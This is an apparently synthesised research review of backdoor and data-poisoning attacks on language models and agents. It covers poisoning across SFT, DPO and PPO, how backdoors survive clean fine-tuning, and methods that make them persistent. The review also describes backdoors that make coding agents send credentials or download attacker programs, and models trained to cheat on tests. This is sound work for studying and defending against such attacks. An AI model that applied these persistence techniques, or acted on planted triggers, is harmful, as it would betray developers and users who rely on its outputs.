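Another control weakens this evidence for attacker triggers that were inserted words or sentences. Replacing such a trigger with a harmless insertion produced about as much overlap as a defensive trigger did, so much of the overlap may reflect the model's general response to text that doesn't belong in the prompt. The merging explanation has better support when the attacker's trigger was a sentence structure or writing style, because the defensive triggers overlapped with it clearly more than harmless rewording did.

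Adding more defensive backdoors did not always help. In tests on the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, four defensive triggers reduced the ASR of every insult backdoor to 0.5% or less, but with six, the ASRs ranged from 39% to 97%. Kim and Lee suggest that with too many triggers the model learns to respond abnormally to anything unusual in a prompt, including the attacker's trigger. They did not test data poisoned by several attackers, which could also expose the model to too many triggers.

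## Poisoning by different parties at successive stages of post-training

Several parties can plant backdoors in a language model before its release, because developers turn a raw model into a chatbot in several rounds of training, often with data from different suppliers. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned these rounds separately and together. Clean safety training suppressed a backdoor planted in the first round, but when a later round contained poison with the same trigger, the earlier poison made the attack stronger. When the two rounds used different triggers, as they would if the attackers acted independently, the first trigger had little effect by the end of training.

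### The stages and who supplies their data

A pretrained language model has only learned to continue text. Post-training makes it useful, and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from prompts paired with good answers. Next comes preference training, in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer can use these choices in two ways.

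Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the current model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_SFT(y|x) the probability that the SFT model gave it. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO raises the margin

m = β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_SFT(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_SFT(y⁻|x))]

where β is a constant that controls how far the model moves from its starting point.

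The other way is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers get SFT examples from annotators, public datasets and other AI models, and they often get preference data from outsourced annotators. In Rando and Tramèr (2023), *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, the attacker is one of these outsourced annotators, who writes harmful requests containing a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Users can also poison the training data by rating a chatbot's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested such an attack with DPO, and the planted content appeared in 5% of open-ended answers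 when 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned.

An attacker's control depends on which stage they poison. With SFT data, they write the exact answer the model will learn. If they poison preference data for PPO, they can only influence the reward model, and the language model still has to produce a harmful answer before the reward model can give it a high score. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning 0.5% of the preference data lowered the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%, but that it took about 5% for the backdoor to reach the language model. DPO has no separate reward model. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports harmful behaviour from DPO with 0.5% of the data poisoned when the most influential examples were chosen, and with 4% to 5% when examples were chosen at random.

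### Poisoning rates and measures of success

Sanderson and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their SFT data had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. To poison one of these refusal examples, they added a fixed trigger phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. For DPO and PPO, they used a public dataset of preferences about harmlessness, added the trigger to some prompts, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers for those prompts. At every stage, the aim was to make the model comply with harmful requests.

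The two poisoning rates are percentages of very different totals. The SFT rate is a percentage of the 4,500 refusals only, so 0.5% is about 22 examples. Pathmanathan and colleagues count 42,537 pairs in the preference set, so 1% is about 425 pairs if Sanderson and colleagues used all of it. Sanderson and colleagues add the two rates to get a total "budget", which hides this difference.

The researchers measured attack success rate (ASR) on 250 harmful requests with the trigger added. Any answer that agreed to help counted as a success, even if it gave no harmful information. Refusals and nonsense counted as failures. They also scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data, which tends to give lower scores to answers with more harmful detail.

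### Clean preference training silences the backdoor

Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave the SFT backdoor an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%, while the model still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger. After clean DPO or clean PPO, the ASR was near zero at every model size. In Qwen3 1.7B, clean DPO reduced it to 0% at every SFT poisoning rate tested, up to 4%.

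The choice of target probably contributed to this. The clean preference pairs taught the models to avoid harmful answers, the opposite of what the backdoor does, so the training could counteract the backdoor without including its trigger. Clean DPO doesn't always have this effect. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor that made an agent issue a malicious command worked on 92.0% of prompts before clean DPO and 91.3% after it, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

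Some backdoors even survive training aimed at the behaviour they produce. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, studied a model whose layers were divided among several participants, one of them malicious. During SFT, this participant gradually added a backdoor to a quarter of the layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The model complied with 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, and still complied with more than 60% after safety training. When the participant added the whole backdoor at the start of SFT, the same safety training erased it. The gradual version may have lasted better partly because less SFT followed the final additions.

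### The same trigger at both stages

Sanderson and colleagues then poisoned SFT and DPO with the same trigger. The table shows their results for Qwen3 1.7B, with the approximate number of poisoned examples calculated from the sizes of the two datasets.

| SFT poison | DPO poison | Poisoned examples | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8% |
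| None | 2% | 851 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 448 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 303 | 60.8% |

Splitting the poison between the stages gave a higher ASR than putting 1.5% into DPO alone, and the ASR rose faster during training. The final ASRs differed by 18 of the 250 requests. The choice of requests can't explain a gap that large, although another training run might give a different one. The advantage is larger when measured by number of examples instead of percentages, because about 22 poisoned SFT examples let the attacker reach 100% ASR with at least 200 fewer poisoned preference pairs.

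The attack in the last row used the fewest poisoned examples of any successful attack in the table, so its lower ASR is unsurprising. The researchers instead describe it as a larger budget that achieved less, since 2% and 0.5% add up to 2.5%.

They call the two attacks additive, but the attack success rates clearly do not add up, because SFT poison alone contributed nothing. The definition of DPO's margin shows what does add. For a triggered prompt x, take one harmful answer h and one refusal r, and let m be the margin with h as the preferred answer. Rearranging the definition gives

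log(π(h|x) / π(r|x)) = log(π_SFT(h|x) / π_SFT(r|x)) + m/β

The left side is the log-odds that the final model gives the harmful answer rather than the refusal, which equal the log-odds after SFT plus the change DPO makes. Suppose the log-odds after SFT are +2 in a model poisoned during SFT and −6 in one that was not.

- Clean DPO changes the log-odds by −7. The model with SFT poison ends at −5 and gives the harmful answer less than 1% of the time.
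- Poisoned DPO changes them by +5. The model without SFT poison ends at −1 and gives the harmful answer 27% of the time. The model with SFT poison ends at +7 and gives it more than 99% of the time.

In this invented case, poisoning SFT has almost no visible effect if DPO is clean, but it greatly strengthens the effect of poisoned DPO. In real training, the change DPO makes also depends on the starting model, so the effects of the two stages aren't independent.

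Sanderson and colleagues use "single-attacker illusion" to mean the false reassurance that comes from testing each attack separately. The warning is justified for SFT poison, which seems harmless if a developer tests it only with clean preference training. It applies less to DPO poison, which reached 92.8% on its own.

### Why PPO needed poison at both stages

In the PPO experiments, poisoning only one stage left the attack success rate near zero, whether the poison was in the SFT data or in 5% of the preference data. Poisoning both stages largely succeeded in the larger models. In Llama 3 8B, when 5% of the preference data was poisoned, poisoning 0.5% of the SFT refusals was enough to make triggered answers clearly more harmful.

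Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack even when 10% of the preference data was poisoned. However, the researchers label their main grid of PPO results as coming from Qwen3 1.7B, and the combined attack mostly succeeds in that grid. The label is probably a mistake, since their reward scores for Llama 3 8B show the same pattern as the grid.

PPO may need both attacks because it relies on the model's own answers. The SFT backdoor would supply the harmful answers that the poisoned reward model then reinforces. At a rate of 5%, the preference set contains about 2,100 triggered prompts. If the model answers each prompt once and complies 90% of the time, the poisoned reward model can reward about 1,900 harmful answers, compared with about two if the model complies 0.1% of the time. Counting the harmful answers during PPO would test this explanation, but Sanderson and colleagues did not do so.

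Rando and Tramèr had reported that poisoning 5% of the preference data was enough, but they also included the poisoned conversations in their SFT data, so their main experiment attacked two stages. They say the attack also works with clean SFT data, which conflicts with the later result. Since 5% was the lowest rate at which their attack worked, modest differences between the models or training methods could explain the disagreement.

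Reinforcement learning that uses an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, has no human preferences to poison, so Sanderson and colleagues left it out. However, this kind of training does not necessarily remove earlier backdoors. Zhan and colleagues found that a backdoor still present after SFT also survived this training.

### Attackers who choose different triggers

The successful "collaborations" come from what Sanderson and colleagues call the single-adversary scenario, in which one attacker poisons several stages with the same trigger. Two attackers could do this if they agreed on a trigger, but strangers would be unlikely to pick the same phrase by chance. It is more realistic that a developer would use one supplier's poisoned data at several stages. In Rando and Tramèr's work, for example, an annotator's poisoned conversations went into SFT, the reward model and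 PPO.

Sanderson and colleagues gave each stage its own trigger to simulate independent attackers. They poisoned 1% of the SFT refusals and 1% of the DPO pairs for Llama 3 8B, then scored the model's answers to 100 harmful requests with each combination of triggers.

| Trigger in the request | Mean reward score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.14 |
| SFT trigger | 0.44 |
| DPO trigger | −5.23 |
| Both | About the same as for the DPO trigger |

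The SFT trigger lowered the mean by 0.70 points and the DPO trigger by 6.37, about nine times as much. The smaller drop could mean that about one answer in nine was as harmful as those the DPO trigger produced, or that many answers were slightly worse, but the means alone don't show which.

The researchers conclude that the later poison dominates, but they varied the amount of poison along with the order. One percent of the DPO pairs is about 425 examples, compared with 45 for SFT. The result with both triggers is also weak evidence of dominance, because if the DPO trigger already made most answers harmful, adding the SFT trigger could not have made them much worse.

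The experiment also does not show that the second backdoor overwrote the first. Clean DPO alone nearly eliminates the attack success of an SFT backdoor, so the second backdoor had little left to destroy. The DPO poison might even have contributed to the SFT trigger's remaining effect, if learning to comply after one unusual phrase made the model respond to another. Testing the SFT trigger on a model trained with clean SFT data and poisoned DPO data would show whether this happened. The same effect may explain how BadNets recovered in the ten-trigger sequence.

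The DPO data also contained nothing that would maintain the SFT trigger. Sivapiromrat and colleagues, by contrast, planted three triggers in one shared set of training data, and all three kept working.

With PPO, poisoning 3% of the preference data had almost no effect, even when its own trigger was present, and the SFT trigger had no measurable effect. This is a weak test of how the two backdoors interact, because neither was working by the end of training.

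### Clean DPO between two poisoned stages

Sanderson and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B with SFT, DPO and PPO, in that order. They always poisoned 5% of the preference data for PPO and varied which earlier stages they also poisoned.

When only SFT and PPO were poisoned, the clean DPO stage between them suppressed the SFT backdoor, and the poisoned PPO did not restore it. When DPO and PPO were poisoned, triggered answers were still clearly more harmful late in PPO. Poisoning all three stages also produced a strong attack. The researchers therefore describe clean DPO as a filter that stops an SFT backdoor from reaching PPO.

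The DPO backdoor lasted into PPO with help from poison in the PPO data. None of the three-stage runs ended with clean PPO, so they do not show that the DPO backdoor would have survived without that help. DPO also used full fine-tuning, while PPO used LoRA, which Luong and Chen found generally removes less of a backdoor. Full fine-tuning may therefore partly explain why DPO appeared to be so effective at removing backdoors. However, clean PPO suppressed the SFT backdoor even with LoRA, so full fine-tuning was not necessary for that.

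### Dormant backdoors and cheaper relearning

The two-stage experiments show that SFT poison makes a later attack easier, but not that a backdoor can return after its ASR has reached zero. Poisoned DPO replaced clean DPO instead of following it, so it started from a model whose backdoor had not yet been suppressed and may have just kept that backdoor working. The experiments therefore do not directly test Sanderson and colleagues' view that the suppressed SFT backdoor is dormant.

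In the three-stage pipeline, PPO failed to revive a silenced backdoor, but this doesn't prove that the backdoor was erased. If PPO needs harmful answers to reinforce, it may be unable to revive a backdoor that no longer produces any, even if much of the link between the trigger and harmful answers remains in the weights. A second round of DPO with poisoned pairs would be a better test.

Experiments on image classifiers provide more direct evidence of dormancy. Min, Qin and colleagues (*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, 2024) used several defences to reduce backdoors' ASR to low levels, then briefly retrained the models on data with a few poisoned examples. After two of the leading defences, the average ASR returned to about 82% and 85%. The ASR stayed low in models that had never had a backdoor, so the retraining was reviving something left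 in the weights. It also stayed low when the defence had trained the model on correctly labelled images containing the actual trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar contrast between defended and clean models.

In language models, the difference can be much smaller. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, suppressed a backdoor in a LoRA adapter by removing the part of its weights that responded most to the trigger. The attack success rate fell from 60.4% to zero, then rose to 100% after one pass over five poisoned examples. The clean base model was still at 0% after one pass but reached 100% after two, so with the suppressed backdoor an attacker needed only one fewer pass over five examples.

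They also trained a model with an adapter trained on harmless data on the same poison, and its ASR was only 41.7% after two passes. The choice of control therefore matters. Sanderson and colleagues' models should be compared with one that went through the same SFT and DPO on clean data, since a base model without that training might learn the backdoor at a different speed.

How the developer suppresses a behaviour also affects whether it returns. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hinted at a wrong answer. SFT on correct answers reduced the cheating rate in GPT-OSS-20B from 70.3% to 5.9%, but behaviour suppressed this way often came back easily. The suppression usually lasted longer when they used reinforcement learning to make models recover from partly written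 bad answers. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, SFT held up better than reinforcement learning against a large amount of retraining on the cheating data.

Research on toxic language suggests how DPO might hide a behaviour without removing it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO barely changed any individual weight. Its many small changes steered the model away from internal states that produce toxic text, and the researchers could easily reverse the effect. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) argues that quieting a few "toxic neurons" is an incomplete explanation of how DPO works. Neither result shows whether a backdoor survives DPO, because a model can keep the ability to write harmful text but lose the link between that ability and a trigger.

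If relearning a backdoor is easier than learning it for the first time, the SFT poison must have left some difference in the weights. This could be part of the link to the trigger, or a general weakening of the model's refusals that would help any trigger. A test could start with a model whose backdoor was suppressed by clean DPO, then train one copy on new poison with the old trigger and another on the same amount of poison with an unfamiliar trigger. If the old trigger was learned faster than the new one, and a model that had never had a backdoor learned both equally easily, part of the original link must have survived.

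## Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of a backdoored coding model

Most developers who adapt a downloaded model don't add poisoned data of their own. Zhan and colleagues tested this case by training backdoored coding agents first on clean examples and then with reinforcement learning. The clean examples removed most of each backdoor but never all of it, and reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. How much survives depends on several properties of the released model, and an attacker who knows them can make a backdoor much more persistent.

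### What each stage did

The researchers planted the same backdoor in three open coding models from the Qwen family, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a code comment, which an attacker could leave in a file for the agent to read. The target output was a command that sends a file of login credentials to the attacker.

The researchers then trained each model further, as an unsuspecting developer might. They ran 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on records of successful software repairs, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on further repair tasks. A working repair earned full reward, and one that resembled the correct solution earned partial reward.

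| Model | ASR at release | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

With 100 triggered inputs per measurement, the drop during SFT is far too large to be chance. The backdoors also survived both stages, since seven successes in 100 imply a true rate between about 3% and 14%, and none of the matching inputs without the trigger produced the command. But the test cannot detect small effects of reinforcement learning. When rates are near 20%, two measurements must differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

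The same limit applies to signs that reinforcement learning strengthened a backdoor. In a second test, where the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the 30-billion-parameter model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6% to 12%, which is only one and a half times the standard error of the difference. A 7-billion-parameter model showed a clearer rise, from 51% to 70%, but it came from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's, developer's and test data partly overlapped. That model's ASR rose by only about four points in the main test.

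Reinforcement learning may have preserved the backdoors because it changed the models very little. The optimizer limits the change in a weight at each step to roughly the learning rate. Reinforcement learning used a hundredth of SFT's learning rate and a twentieth as many steps, so it could move a typical weight only about 1/2,000 as far. The models' ordinary performance hardly changed either. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 20 of 300 benchmark tasks before reinforcement learning and 27 after it, a difference that could easily be chance, and the other two models did not improve.

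A longer run would therefore be a better test, especially since companies such as Cursor use reinforcement learning on a large scale. There is some evidence that the result would hold. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which Zhan and colleagues cite, reinforcement learning did make agents better at ordinary tasks but left the attack success rate almost unchanged.

The largest model is also a doubtful example of a realistic attack. It solved 101 of the 300 tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 20 afterward, and the later training did not restore its performance. A developer who compared it with the original would have had good reason to reject it.

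### How clean training erodes a backdoor

The effect of a clean training step on a backdoor follows from a standard approximation. For a small change d in the weights θ, the backdoor loss L_b and its gradient g_b satisfy

L_b(θ + d) ≈ L_b(θ) + g_b · d

A clean training step of size η changes the weights by −η g_c, where g_c is the gradient of the clean loss. This changes the backdoor loss by about −η (g_b · g_c), where g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss. The backdoor loss after the step therefore depends on how low it was before, which Zhan and colleagues call backdoor strength, and on whether the two gradients point in similar directions, which they call gradient compatibility.

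Suppose the backdoor loss is 0.05, so the model gives the target a probability of e^−0.05, or about 0.95. If η is 0.01 and the product of the gradients is −2, each clean step adds 0.02 to the loss. After 50 such steps, the loss is 1.05 and the target's probability has fallen to e^−1.05, or about 0.35.

This calculation assumes that the product stays at −2 throughout, which is unrealistic. As a backdoor weakens, the gradient of its loss grows, so each further step does more damage. Take the simplest case, in which the model chooses between the target and one normal response, and each clean step lowers the target's score relative to the other by a fixed amount. A step that initially adds 0.02 to the loss lowers the score by 0.41. The target's probability then reaches 50% after

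log(p / (1 − p)) / 0.41

steps, where p is the starting probability. With a starting loss of 0.05, that is about 7 steps, whereas the straight-line calculation gives 32. With a starting loss of 0.001, it is about 17 steps. Both backdoors would probably have had an attack success rate close to 100% at release, but the stronger one lasts more than twice as long.

The approximation can also overestimate the damage. Once a model has learned the clean examples well, g_c becomes small and further training on them hardly changes the weights. This may explain why continued SFT had little effect on Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. Another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 examples lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%, and it stayed at 16% through 800 more.

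When the model was trained on examples it had not seen, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 2%. New data may be much better at removing a backdoor than more passes through the old data. However, the new examples were records of failed repairs, and training on them lasted nearly four times as long as training on the old ones. Either difference could account for part of the drop.

### Testing the two factors

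Zhan and colleagues tested the explanation by making variants of one backdoored model that differed mainly in strength or mainly in compatibility, then giving them all the same SFT. They define the two factors as

strength = −log(L_b)

compatibility = (g_b · g_c) / |g_b|

leaving aside a tiny constant in the first. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors had an ASR of 23% after SFT and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, the ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not steadily.

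These experiments used the earlier, overlapping data, on which even the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model kept an attack success rate of 40%. The researchers also measured compatibility with the developer's training data, which an attacker would not normally have. The results support the two factors as an explanation for backdoor survival but provide less evidence of how well anyone could predict it.

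Backdoors may also need to stay inactive on ordinary inputs to survive further training. In two variants, the model issued the malicious command on 87% and 99% of inputs without the trigger, and both backdoors disappeared during the first pass through the clean data. The clean examples could correct this behaviour directly because they contained the kind of input that produced it. Both variants also had negative compatibility, so the experiment does not establish which property caused the backdoors to disappear.

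### Backdoors designed to last

An attacker can increase both factors before releasing a model. Zhan and colleagues did this with a method called PersistBD, using data that did not come from the developer to estimate the direction of clean training.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after SFT | With PersistBD, after SFT | With PersistBD, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 21% | 22% |
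| 7 billion | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 37% | 36% |

Chance alone would not easily produce gains as large as the three seen after SFT. After both stages, the models solved at least as many ordinary tasks as models with the ordinary backdoor, so the developer would have seen no additional loss of quality.

The two factors do not explain the differences between models. After PersistBD, the backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model was stronger and more compatible than the one in the 7-billion-parameter model, yet its ASR after SFT was half as high. Compatibility describes only the first step of training, and the larger model's weights may have moved away from their starting point differently.

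Cui and colleagues developed P-Trojan, a method that chooses a trigger for which the backdoor and the clean task have similar gradients, meaning that learning either one changes the model in a similar direction. They planted backdoors in small language models that classified the sentiment of film reviews, then fine-tuned the models twice, first on clean film reviews and then on programming and mathematics problems with some clean film reviews mixed in.

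| Model and type of backdoor | ASR at release | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ordinary | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, direct edit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, direct edit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The order of the rounds made little difference. When the Qwen model trained on programming and mathematics first, the attack success rate was 99% after that round and 98% after the round on film reviews.

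Including film reviews in the second round mattered more. Without them, the Qwen model's attack success rate fell to 67%, and its accuracy on film reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Developers often mix in old data so that a model does not forget an earlier task. Doing so also preserves the backdoor if the backdoor's gradient points in a similar direction to that task's gradient.

The directly edited backdoors may never have worked, although their retention of about 1 makes them look very durable. For these backdoors, Cui and colleagues used the editing method's original set-up instead of targeting the refusal message used for the others. If the target in that set-up was one of the two sentiment labels, a model would produce it for about half the reviews by chance. An ASR that stays near 50% would then mean that the backdoor had little effect to begin with.

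P-Trojan was less successful in coding agents. When Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their 7-billion-parameter model and the earlier data, the attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning was 52%, compared with 40% for the ordinary backdoor and 80% for PersistBD. The 12-point gain over the ordinary backdoor could be due to chance. Software repair records vary much more than two-label film reviews, so it may be harder to find a trigger that aligns with all of them.

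### Parts of the model that barely move

Clean training can damage a backdoor only through the weights it changes. Writing out the approximation weight by weight makes this clear:

change in L_b ≈ sum over all weights i of g_b,i × d_i

Here d_i is the total change in weight i. A weight that doesn't change adds nothing to the sum, however important it is to the backdoor.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, applied this idea to models that control robots, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Users normally fine-tune these models for a particular robot or set of tasks. The researchers found that fine-tuning changed some parts of the model 100 to 1,000 times less than others. They put a backdoor only in the parts that barely changed, and used an everyday object in the scene as its trigger.

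After clean fine-tuning on simulated tasks, Zhou and colleagues' backdoor had an average attack success rate of 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for an earlier method, BadVLA. The two methods differ in more than where they put the backdoor, so Zhou and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using only their own method and varying which parts of the model it changed.

| Location of the backdoor | Tasks completed without the trigger | Tasks completed with the trigger | ASR |
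|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that barely move | 95% | 3% | 95.3% |
| Whole model | 92% | 53% | 42.2% |
| Parts that move most | 85% | 83% | 10.8% |

The attack success rate here measures lost performance instead of a particular malicious action. If T and N are the shares of tasks that the backdoored model completes with and without the trigger, and T₀ and N₀ are the same shares for a clean model, then

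ASR = (1 − T/T₀) × (N/N₀)

with a maximum of 100%. A robot that drops a cup when the trigger is present counts the same as one that carries out the attacker's chosen movement. The formula also gives a positive score to a model that has simply become worse at its job. In the last row of the table, the trigger lowered the success rate by only two points, so most of the 10.8% reflects general damage.

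The comparison supports the idea that a backdoor's location matters, but Zhou and colleagues do not give the attack success rate (ASR) of the three versions before fine-tuning. The parts of the model that fine-tuning changes most are close to the output that controls the robot's movements, and may be less able to recognise an object in a camera image. A backdoor there could have been weak from the start, leaving little for fine-tuning to remove.

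The method also worked on two other robot-control models, with average attack success rates of 85.9% and 91.7% in simulation. On a physical robot arm the average was 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for BadVLA. But the clean model completed only 29% of the physical tasks, so failures caused by the trigger are harder to distinguish from ordinary ones.

### Flat regions of the loss

Even when training moves the important weights, the backdoor may tolerate the change. A more accurate version of the approximation adds a term for curvature:

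L_b(θ + d) ≈ L_b(θ) + g_b · d + ½ d · H d

The matrix H describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If its entries are small, the region is flat and the backdoor loss stays low even if the weights move a considerable distance. In a sharply curved region, a short move can destroy the backdoor.

Pham, Ta and colleagues tested this idea on image classifiers in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*. Some of their models learned the backdoor with a training method that favours flat regions. Some also went through a stage of clean training before release, meant to move them to a point where later fine-tuning would not remove the backdoor. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 after three kinds of fine-tuning by the user.

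| Preparation before release | Gentle fine-tuning | Stronger fine-tuning | Fine-tuning that favours flat regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 14% | 2% | 3% |
| Flat region only | 29% | 3% | 100% |
| Clean stage only | 96% | 41% | 6% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Flatness alone did little to help the backdoor survive the first two kinds of fine-tuning, but combining it with the clean stage made a large difference. The clean stage alone failed against the third kind. These results don't fit a simple rule that flatter backdoors last longer.

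The models with both preparations also had smaller gradients when user fine-tuning began. They had already trained on clean images from the same dataset and may have had little left to learn. If so, the backdoor survived partly because the weights moved less, not because it tolerated more movement. Comparing models whose weights had moved equally far during fine-tuning would separate the two explanations.

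Using the same dataset throughout also makes the test easier for the attacker than adapting the model to a new task would. On a set of larger photographs in ten classes, a backdoor with both preparations still had an attack success rate of 77% after the stronger fine-tuning, which is high but well below the CIFAR-10 result.

### A backdoor that gradient descent cannot change

In theory, an attacker can prevent erosion altogether. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can convert a neural network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every weight. In the formula for a clean training step, g_c is then zero, so the step leaves the backdoor unchanged. The construction uses redundancy so that no single weight can change the output by itself.

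The proof requires the network to make a hard yes-or-no decision that stays the same under small changes. Most modern models, including language models, instead produce probabilities that respond at least slightly to changes in their weights. The proof also covers only training that follows the gradient of a loss on the network's outputs, so the guarantee would not apply if a developer added random noise to the weights or replaced the final layer with an ordinary one.

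If every gradient is zero, the model cannot learn the developer's task either. The training loss would stay constant from the first step, and anyone trying to adapt the model would soon notice. A useful attack must protect the backdoor while leaving the model able to learn, and this theorem does not show how to do that.

The persistence result does not depend on cryptography, unlike the paper's main results on detection. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can use a digital signature scheme to give any model a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find by testing the model's answers. It may still be possible to remove such a backdoor, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites later work, partly by the same researchers, on removing backdoors without detecting them first.

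### Similar and dissimilar training data

A developer's choice of fine-tuning data affects how far the weights move and in which direction. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, studied this with backdoors meant to be useful, such as one that makes a model refuse harmful requests and another that makes it identify itself. They planted them in four language models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using triggers in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's text. They then fine-tuned the models either on general instructions and answers, similar to the data used to plant the backdoors, or on computer code.

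The backdoors often survived training on general instructions, while training on code weakened some of them. The refusal backdoor was more fragile than the others in certain models. Li and colleagues show these results only in a chart and do not establish that the two kinds of fine-tuning changed the models equally. Training on code may have weakened the backdoors more because code was less familiar to the models and so moved the weights further.

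Similarity did not protect the ordinary backdoors of Cui and colleagues, which almost vanished from two of the three models after training on clean examples of the task they targeted. The gradient formula is consistent with both results. Similar data tend to use the same weights as the backdoor, so the product g_b · g_c is likely to be large in magnitude, but it can be positive or negative. Training on clean film reviews worked against an ordinary trigger and in favour of one that Cui and colleagues had chosen because it agreed with the task.

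Li and colleagues found that their backdoors lasted best when later training left the system prompt largely alone, and less well when the new data contained strong or competing system instructions. Those examples are the most similar to the trigger and teach the model a different response to it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately choose such data.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data can also remove much of a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of coding tasks to plant a backdoor that made a language model reveal its system prompt. After they fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 40%. The model sorted articles as well as one that had never had the backdoor, so the remaining backdoor could not be detected from its performance on the new task.

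Some backdoors become active only after clean fine-tuning. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) showed this for image models in *Poison-then-Hide*, where the backdoors then succeeded up to 97% of the time.

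## Backdoors followed through a full clean post-training pipeline

An attacker can plant a backdoor during pretraining, before a language model learns to follow instructions, by getting poisoned documents into the web text that developers collect. The backdoor then has to survive every later stage of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers planted a backdoor this way and followed it until the model was a working agent. The strongest version lost almost none of its effectiveness in the stages after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which was the first point at which they could test it fairly. But results varied greatly with the trigger, the wording of the poisoned documents and chance. Other experiments suggest that a backdoor's survival depends more on what it does than on how early it enters the model.

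### From poisoned web text to an agent

The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of this text. The backdoor was meant to make the model output a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's site.

Each model then went through clean post-training. SFT used about 150,000 examples, mostly of shell commands and general questions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used 9,369 pairs of answers about harmlessness, and reinforcement learning used 200 shell tasks with automatically checked results.

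One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a company's name inside a file path, which could appear in a user's own request. The researchers tested each model on about 1,000 triggered requests, 32 times each, and counted a request as a success if any attempt produced the command. The table shows averages over three training runs in which the poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose.

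| Model | Trigger | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Range of the three final results | Final ASR per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
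| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

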